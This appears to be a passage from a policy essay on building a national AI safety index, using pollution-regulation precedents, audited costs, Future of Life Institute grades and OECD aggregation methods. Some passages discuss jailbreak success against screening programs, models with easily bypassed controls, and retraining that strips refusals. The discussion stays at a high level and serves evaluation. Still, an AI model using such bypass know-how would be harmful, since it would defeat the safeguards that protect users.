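*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, gives totals from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron reported and the *Financial Times* verified. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. An index-maker would need OpenAI's internal records to tell how much of the computing was used to answer customers and how much to test new models for dangerous abilities.

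The result also depends on whether safety spending is divided by costs or by revenue. If OpenAI had spent $500 million on safety (an invented figure), that would be 1.5 per cent of its costs or 3.8 per cent of its revenue. A profitable company would look better when its spending is divided by costs than by revenue.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it now has to publish audited accounts. American accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not how much of that was for safety. A company that gives a safety figure does so voluntarily and can decide what to include.

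Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, reported research and development costs of about 2.2 billion yuan for 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. This total doesn't separate safety from other research. Alibaba's accounts cover its whole group, including its online shops, while DeepSeek and Mistral have no public shareholders to report to.

Companies sometimes announce how much computing power they will give to safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received close to that share, and OpenAI disbanded it the same month. An index that counted the promise as spending would have greatly overstated what OpenAI gave the team.

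Published research is easier to count. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues estimated that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety, and urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. Oscar Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024.

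These counts are old, and even new ones would be weak evidence of safety practice. A company can publish excellent research on jailbreaks and still sell a model that is vulnerable to them, or it can keep its best security work secret for good reasons. A Chinese or French developer can also use the published methods without writing a paper.

### Having a safeguard and having one that works

Hermesdorf told the Senate committee that Teepak's scrubbers were more than 95 per cent efficient at recovering hydrogen sulphide and controlling its smell. An inspector can check a claim like that by measuring the gas before and after the scrubber. A badly maintained scrubber that catches only 60 per cent of the gas lets out 40 per cent, eight times the share let out by one that catches 95 per cent. An index that recorded only whether a factory had a scrubber would give factories with either one the same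 score.

The question in Section 5 about the "level of technology employed" could refer to either the equipment or how well it performs. The difference is large for AI. GLM-5.3, for example, had controls that were easily bypassed.

A low failure rate can also be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose 4.4 per cent of jailbreaks get past a screening program, and an attacker tries 50 different ones. If each has the same independent chance, the probability that at least one works is

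$$1 - (1 - 0.044)^{50} \approx 0.89$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since a program that stops one trick will often stop similar ones. But when Anthropic invited the public to attack its screening program in February 2025, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels within a week. The program protects much better if the developer also closes an attacker's account after the first few attempts, so an assessor has to test the safeguards together.

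Outsiders can do this for some safeguards but not others.

| Safeguard | Can outsiders see that it exists? | Can outsiders see whether it works? |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Yes, by asking the model | Largely, by trying jailbreaks |
| Screening program | Often, from blocked answers | Largely, if the developer lets them keep attacking |
| Watching accounts for abuse | Partly, when accounts are closed | Only with permission to pose as abusers |
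| Protection of weights | Only from company statements or certificates | No, unless the company allows a trial break-in |
| Limits on internal use | Only from company statements | No |

*Measuring Environmental Regulatory Stringency*, an earlier version of Brunel and Levinson's paper, proposes a new measure based on emissions data. The closest AI equivalent is the share of attacks that get through. The index-maker could measure this directly, but it already belongs under safeguards in the attainment score, so including it in the technology score would count the same test twice. It would be better to publish an unscored list of the tools each developer uses and let the tests show whether those tools work.

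### Uses for audited costs

Spending is at least harder to fake than a safety framework. A company can write an impressive document in a week, but it can't easily invent a year of salaries, invoices and computing logs that an auditor will accept. If an auditor had been checking OpenAI's computing logs in 2023, they could have revealed much sooner the gap between the 20 per cent promise and what the safety team received.

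An audit can confirm that a company spent its money as reported, but the company may still have wasted it. If a higher cost score brought good publicity, a developer could hire a large safety team, ignore its advice, and pass the audit.

The other reason to collect costs is that Boren's duty depended on what a foreign producer would have to spend to meet American standards. The difference between two countries' costs doesn't give that figure. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the Commerce Department found in 1979 that environmental controls cost American copper producers 6.6 cents a pound and those in Peru and Chile 0.5 cents. The gap was 6.1 cents, but a Peruvian smelter might have needed to spend 3 cents or 9 cents a pound on new equipment to meet the American standard.

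*Effects of Environmental Regulations on Trade and Competitiveness* warns that officials would have to work out this hypothetical cost, in time as well as money. It adds that meeting a stricter standard can lead a company to improve its manufacturing, which would offset some of the expense. Audited accounts would at least provide real prices. If Z.ai paid $2 million for outside testing last year, that is a better guide to what more testing would cost than an American competitor's guess. An agency that wanted a duty would therefore have good reason to collect these figures, but it could keep them in a table separate from the safety index.

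Costs may also be more useful for following one developer over time than for comparing several. Levinson found something similar when he used his index to study foreign investment. States where pollution control cost more had more foreign investment in manufacturing. But when he followed the same states from year to year, this pattern disappeared for manufacturing as a whole, and investment in chemicals fell as costs rose. He concluded that other differences between the states had produced the first result.

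Safety spending is also easier to compare across years at one developer than between developers in different countries. A developer's wages, size and accounting methods usually change slowly, and an auditor can insist on the same definition of safety spending each year. Spending could still fall because the developer had found a cheaper method, as Anthropic did with its screening program. But if a developer halved the computing power it used for safety tests in a year when its models became much more capable, the auditor should ask which tests it had stopped running.

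## Whether one number can stand for a country

So far the index has been calculated only for an invented country with two developers. The Future of Life Institute's company grades can be used to try the method on real countries. These grades are not attainment scores, but averaging them raises the same problems. The institute doesn't calculate country figures, so all the country figures below are new calculations from its published scores and grades.

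In summer 2026 the five American-owned companies averaged 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74. France has only one graded company, so its average is Mistral's 0.33. Boren's bill called for a comparison with the United States, and the result depends heavily on which American figure is the denominator.

| American benchmark | Score | China (0.74) | France (0.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five companies | 1.78 | 41% | 18% |
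| Best company (Anthropic) | 2.66 | 28% | 12% |
| Weakest company (xAI) | 0.65 | 114% | 51% |

### What each benchmark would mean in law

American pollution law already has a rule for choosing a benchmark. Under the Clean Air Act's section on hazardous air pollutants, in the U.S. Code (2014), the limit for a new factory must be at least as strict as what the best-controlled similar factory achieves. The limit for existing factories can be looser, but it must at least match the average of the best 12 per cent, or of the best five if there are fewer than 30 factories of that kind.

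There are fewer than 30 frontier developers, and the institute graded five American ones, so the "best five" would be all of those, including xAI. The benchmark for an established developer would be 1.78, while a newcomer would have to match Anthropic's 2.66. Holding newcomers to a higher standard makes sense for factories, because it is cheaper to build a scrubber into a new chimney than to add one to an old chimney, but it makes less sense for companies that release a new model every few months.

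The Clean Air Act applies these limits to American factories, but holding only foreigners to an average can lead to a trade complaint, as it did with petrol. From 1995 the EPA required certain qualities of petrol sold in the United States to be no worse than in 1990. It compared most domestic refiners' petrol with what they had made themselves in 1990. Importers had to match the 1990 national average unless they had full records of what they had sold that year, and hardly any did. Venezuela and Brazil complained to the WTO.

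The panel's findings in the WTO's *United States* (1996) record that only three of about 100 American refiners with approved baselines met the national average on every measure. The United States argued that the rule treated imports and domestic petrol equally overall, since the refiners' own baselines also averaged out to the 1990 figure. The panel replied that better treatment of some imports could not make up for worse treatment of others. The United States did not appeal against that finding, and it lost its appeal over whether an environmental exception excused the rule.

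An AI benchmark set at the American average would have the same flaw. Meta (1.32) and xAI (0.65) could keep selling, while a foreign developer that scored 1.5 would fall short. If the United States penalised that developer, it could make the same complaint as Venezuela, although trade rules for services are weaker than those for petrol. A penalty based on a country's average would be even harder to defend, because Z.ai would be penalised for DeepSeek's score.

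The EPA later let foreign refiners use their own 1990 baselines under certain conditions, and a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to the new rule (ELR's *George E. Warren Corp. v. EPA* (1998)). I doubt anyone would want individual baselines for AI, because DeepSeek could comply by staying at 0.47, while Anthropic would fail if it fell from 2.66 to 2.5.

The remaining option is to use the weakest American company, xAI, as the standard. This fits Baucus's condition, in the Senate Finance Committee's record, that competing domestic producers meet the same standard. If xAI's practice is lawful, American law requires no more than xAI already does. A foreign developer penalised for doing worse would have little ground to complain of discrimination. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would pass, and DeepSeek and Mistral would fail.

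This benchmark is nearly useless as public information, though. A headline that China had reached 114 per cent of the American level would sound like praise, even though 0.74 is a D-. An agency that only wants to inform people should use the average and print the individual American scores beside it. It should use the weakest company's score only to decide penalties, if there are any.

### Outcomes and documents

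A country's score depends as much on the choice of domain as on the choice of company. The next table converts the Future of Life Institute's letter grades for each domain into points and averages them by country.

| Domain | United States | China | China as share of US | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current harms | 1.48 | 1.37 | 92% | 73–113% |
| Information sharing | 2.20 | 0.90 | 41% | 35–55% |
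| Safety frameworks | 1.94 | 0.47 | 24% | 21–46% |
| Governance and accountability | 1.60 | 0.23 | 15% | 12–50% |
| Risk assessment | 1.78 | 0 | 0% | 0–39% |
| Existential safety | 0.72 | 0 | 0% | 0–97% |

The table includes the last column because letter grades lose information. The institute appears to round down, since OpenAI's overall 2.28 became a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. An F can therefore stand for anything from 0 to just under 0.7. Z.ai's six letter grades convert to an average of 0.57, but its published score is 0.88. A zero in the table may therefore represent a higher score, and the figure for existential safety gives almost no information about the gap between the countries.

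The contrast between current harms and safety frameworks holds despite the rounding, since their ranges don't overlap. It had already appeared in the domain grades of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), where China scored about 82 per cent of the American average on current harms and 12 per cent on frameworks.

The Chinese companies come much closer to the American ones on the current harms grades, which mostly measure outcomes, than on the framework grades, which measure documents. An index built mainly from documents would make China look about a quarter as careful as the United States, while one built from these outcomes would show the two as nearly equal.

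The documents may still matter. China does well on current harms partly because two American companies did very badly. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited reports that xAI's Grok had mass-produced sexual abuse images of children, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. When China is compared only with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its figure falls from 92 to 61 per cent. American courts and newspapers also expose this kind of harm, and similar incidents in China may get less attention abroad.

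The current harms domain also measures only some outcomes, and one reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The American government's jailbreak test measured another outcome, on which DeepSeek's safeguards scored only 0.07 relative to the American models. That is far worse than DeepSeek's D- for current harms, which is 47 per cent of the American average.

The biggest limit of measuring outcomes is that they only cover what has already gone wrong. A safety framework mostly covers models that can do more damage than today's. Like a chemical plant that has no emergency plan but has never had a fire, a developer without a framework may have a clean record until it trains such a model.

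### Putting scores on one scale

All these percentages assume that grade points measure safety the way kilograms measure weight. A B is worth 3 points and a D is worth 1, but nobody has shown that a company with a B is three times as safe as one with a D. If the institute had numbered its grades from 1 to 5.3 instead of 0 to 4.3, China's average would have gone from 41 to about 62 per cent of the American one without any change in the experts' judgements.

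The order of the companies doesn't depend on the numbering, so a count based on that order is a safer statistic than 41 per cent. There are 15 ways to pair an American company with a Chinese one, and the American company scored higher in 13 of them. The exceptions are xAI against Z.ai and xAI against Alibaba Cloud.

Statisticians have a standard guide to these choices, the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It describes several ways to put different measurements on a common scale:

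- **Ranking** ignores the size of gaps. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are 0.01 apart and Google DeepMind and Meta are 0.69 apart, but each pair is separated by one place.
- **Min-max scaling** gives the lowest score 0 and the highest 1. On this scale China's average is 0.18, with Mistral at the bottom. If the institute dropped Mistral, DeepSeek would become the new zero and China's score would fall to 0.12, although no Chinese company had changed.
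- **Distance to a reference** divides by a chosen figure, as in the first table. The handbook warns that using the leader means relying on an extreme value, which could be an unreliable outlier.

The checklist avoids most of this. A score of 0.8 means a developer met four points out of five, regardless of which other developers are in the index. The checklist still needs a reference for the comparison with the United States.

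The handbook also says that indices too often mix inputs with outputs, such as research spending with the number of new products. It recommends measuring performance by outputs alone, or by outputs per unit of input. On that advice, the cost score should be removed from the country index. If the technology score were also removed, for the reasons given earlier, the invented country would score 0.44 instead of 0.495.

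### Weights

The OECD's handbook says that all weights, including equal ones, are value judgements, whatever method produces them. The Future of Life Institute gives its six domains equal weight. If the experts also weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would be worth 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten information sharing indicators 1/60. A company's plan for controlling superhuman AI would then count two and a half times as much as whether it publishes its system prompts. That ratio may be right, but the number of indicators in each domain is an odd basis for choosing it.

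Changing the weights can change the country comparison a lot. When all six domains have equal weight, China's average from the letter grades is 31 per cent of the American average. Rounding to letter grades hurts China more because it has more Fs. When current harms get half the weight and the rest is spread evenly, China's average is 54 per cent of the American one.

In one method the handbook describes, each expert spreads a budget of points over the indicators. This works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so four areas of practice would be easy. An agency could ask security engineers, biologists and a few foreign regulators to do this, and publish every allocation so that readers could see how much the experts disagreed.

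### Adding or multiplying

The attainment formula averages four scores, so strength in one area can make up for failure in another. This is sometimes acceptable, but good screening on the developer's own service won't restrain a thief who copies the model's weights.

The usual alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root:

$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times s_3 \times s_4)^{1/4}$$

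Suppose Developer P scores 0.9 for testing, safeguards and reporting but only 0.1 for security, while Developer Q scores 0.6 in every area.

| | Added | Multiplied | Lowest area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| Developer Q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

P ranks ahead when the scores are added but behind when they are multiplied. Multiplying also gives P more reason to fix its security. Raising that score from 0.1 to 0.2 would lift P's total from 0.52 to 0.62, while raising testing from 0.9 to 1 would add only about 0.01. If the scores were added, either change would raise the total by 0.025.

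The handbook points out that when area scores are multiplied, a high score can still make up for a low one, though it has to be higher than if the scores were added. It also offers stricter methods that use only which country did better on each indicator. For safety, these can be worse than adding. P beats Q in three areas out of four, so a simple count puts P first despite its terrible security. If the concern is one fatal weakness, it is better to print the lowest area score next to the total.

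The geometric mean also makes the whole score zero if any part of it is zero, so a developer that met no point under reporting would tie with one that did nothing. Replacing zeros with a small number makes the total depend heavily on the number chosen. If P's security were 0, its total would be 0.44 with a replacement of 0.05, and 0.29 with 0.01. The method would need partial credit fine enough to make true zeros rare, and missing data would need the bounds described earlier.

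A country's score also depends on whether the areas are combined before or after averaging across developers. A country might have two developers of equal size, scored in only two areas. One scores 0.9 for safeguards and 0.1 for security, and the other the reverse. Averaging across developers first gives the country 0.5 in each area, and the geometric mean of those is 0.5. Taking the geometric mean within each developer first gives 0.3 for both, so the country gets 0.3. The second order is right, because nobody can combine one developer's safeguards with another's security.

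### Testing how much the choices matter

The OECD's handbook recommends recalculating an index under other reasonable choices and publishing how much the results differ. Here is China's average as a share of the American average after various changes.

| Change | China as share of US |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| Leave out xAI | 36% |
| Leave out DeepSeek | 49% |
| Count Google DeepMind as British | 43% |
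| Compare the middle company in each country | 43% |
| Average the letter grades | 31% |
| Average the letters, with half the weight on current harms | 54% |
| Number the grades from 1 | 62% |
| Use the winter 2025 scores | 56% |

The United States is ahead in every row, so its lead is fairly solid, but the size of that lead is uncertain. The 41 per cent figure would be better quoted as a range of about 30 to 60 per cent.

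Leaving out DeepSeek is a realistic test because the institute could have dropped it. The institute chose companies partly by how their models ranked on a leaderboard in April 2026. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten, but the institute kept it for one more edition because the company continues to invest heavily. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models American officials have tested twice, isn't in the index. Mistral qualifies under a rule that requires at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

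The last row is more worrying. In the seven months between editions, the American average fell from 1.87 to 1.78 and the Chinese average from 1.04 to 0.74. The three Chinese companies' grades for risk assessment fell from a D+ and two Ds to three Fs. Some of the decline may be real, but the institute had also added two indicators on current harms and one expert. An index that moves this much in seven months can't support a claim that a country has improved or declined by a few points.

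### Deciding what counts as an export

The attainment formula weights each developer by its share of exports. With actual export shares, China's average could be anywhere from DeepSeek's 0.47 to Z.ai's 0.88, depending on whose models Americans use most. Sales figures would be a poor measure of that use, because open-weight models are free to download.

Suppose one developer scores 0.6 and earns 90 per cent of its country's AI revenue from the United States. Another scores 0.3 and earns the remaining 10 per cent, but it gives its model away and accounts for 80 per cent of use. The country scores 0.57 if its developers are weighted by revenue and 0.36 if they are weighted by use. Use is the better weight if the index is meant to protect people, and revenue is better if it is meant to promote fair competition.

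Use is hard to measure. A download count gives a student who tries a model once the same weight as a company that runs it for a million customers, and automated systems can inflate the count by downloading the same file repeatedly. An agency could ask the large American cloud companies how much computing each foreign model uses on their machines, but that would miss people who run models on their own hardware. I think reporting use in rough bands, such as "under 10 per cent", would be more honest than giving exact shares.

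### Whose model it is

In January 2025 the American company Microsoft began offering DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service. Microsoft ran the model, took the payment and could cut off abusers. A month later Perplexity, also American, released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Chinese censors forbid. Neither product would appear in trade statistics as an import from China.

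Customs officers usually assign a product to the country where it was last substantially transformed, so cloth from one country can become a shirt from another. This rule works badly for AI. Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's model with far less work than the original training took, but this was enough to change how the model answered sensitive questions. Someone could remove a model's refusals with as little work.

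Responsibility can be divided according to who controls each safety practice. DeepSeek decided how to test R1 before release and how to train it to refuse, so those scores belong to China wherever the model runs. Microsoft controls the screening and the customer accounts on its service, so those scores belong to the United States. A company that modifies a model should be responsible for testing the modified version. This takes more record-keeping than assigning each model to one country, but it would stop China from getting credit for Microsoft's filters or blame for safeguards an American company removed.

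Companies can be as hard to assign to a country as models. If Google DeepMind counts as British because it is based in London, Britain scores 2.01 and ranks above the United States, whose average falls to 1.73. Manus, an AI agent company founded by Chinese engineers, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and its agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude and partly on Alibaba's models. A score for Singapore based on Manus would reflect little that Singapore had done.

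Reassigning a company from one country to another can even raise both countries' averages. Meta's score of 1.32 is below the American average and above the Chinese one. Moving Meta from the American list to the Chinese list would raise the American average to 1.90 and the Chinese average to 0.89, without making any company safer. Meta is clearly American, but reassigning a company with offices in both countries and a score between the two averages could have the same effect.

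A sensible default is to assign a company to the country whose government can most easily order it to stop a release. If two governments could do so, as with Google DeepMind, the index should include the country scores under both assignments.

### Average, spread or worst developer

| Country | Companies | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 | 0.65 | 1.78 | 2.66 |
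| China | 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| France | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

An average describes China reasonably well, because its three companies have similar scores, but it describes the United States badly. No American company scores within 0.2 of the country's average of 1.78, and the gap between the best and worst American scores is nearly five times the gap in China. Differences between the two countries account for about 43 per cent of the variance in scores among these eight companies, and differences among the American companies account for most of the rest. France's average is Mistral's score, because Mistral is the only French company in the index.

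A reasonable argument for scoring a country by its worst developer is that someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the model most likely to give it. Three careful companies don't make a fourth company's model any safer. On this measure the United States gets 0.65 and China 0.47, so China's share rises to 72 per cent.

But the worst score tends to fall as a country gets more developers, even if they are no more careless. If every developer's score were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected worst score would be 0.5 for a country with one developer, 0.25 for a country with three and about 0.17 for a country with five. The worst developer might also be one whose models are too weak to hurt anyone. And if one company's score stays very low, the government gets no credit for improving the others. A worst score is useful only if it leaves out models below a minimum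 level of ability and is published with the company's name.

Statisticians have argued for years about whether to combine indicators into a single number. According to a description quoted in the OECD's handbook, one side thinks such a number can capture something real and is very good at attracting the press, and through it policymakers. The other side would stop at a good set of indicators, because it considers the weights used to combine them arbitrary. Boren wanted attention for the problem, so he would probably have taken the first side.

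For AI the second camp has the better case, mainly because there are so few companies. A single figure is useful despite its faults when the alternative is a table of 2,500 fisheries that few people would read. Nine developers with four scores each fit on one page. That page shows that the United States has both the most careful company in the group and one that scores below two of the three Chinese companies, which an average of the five American companies would not show.
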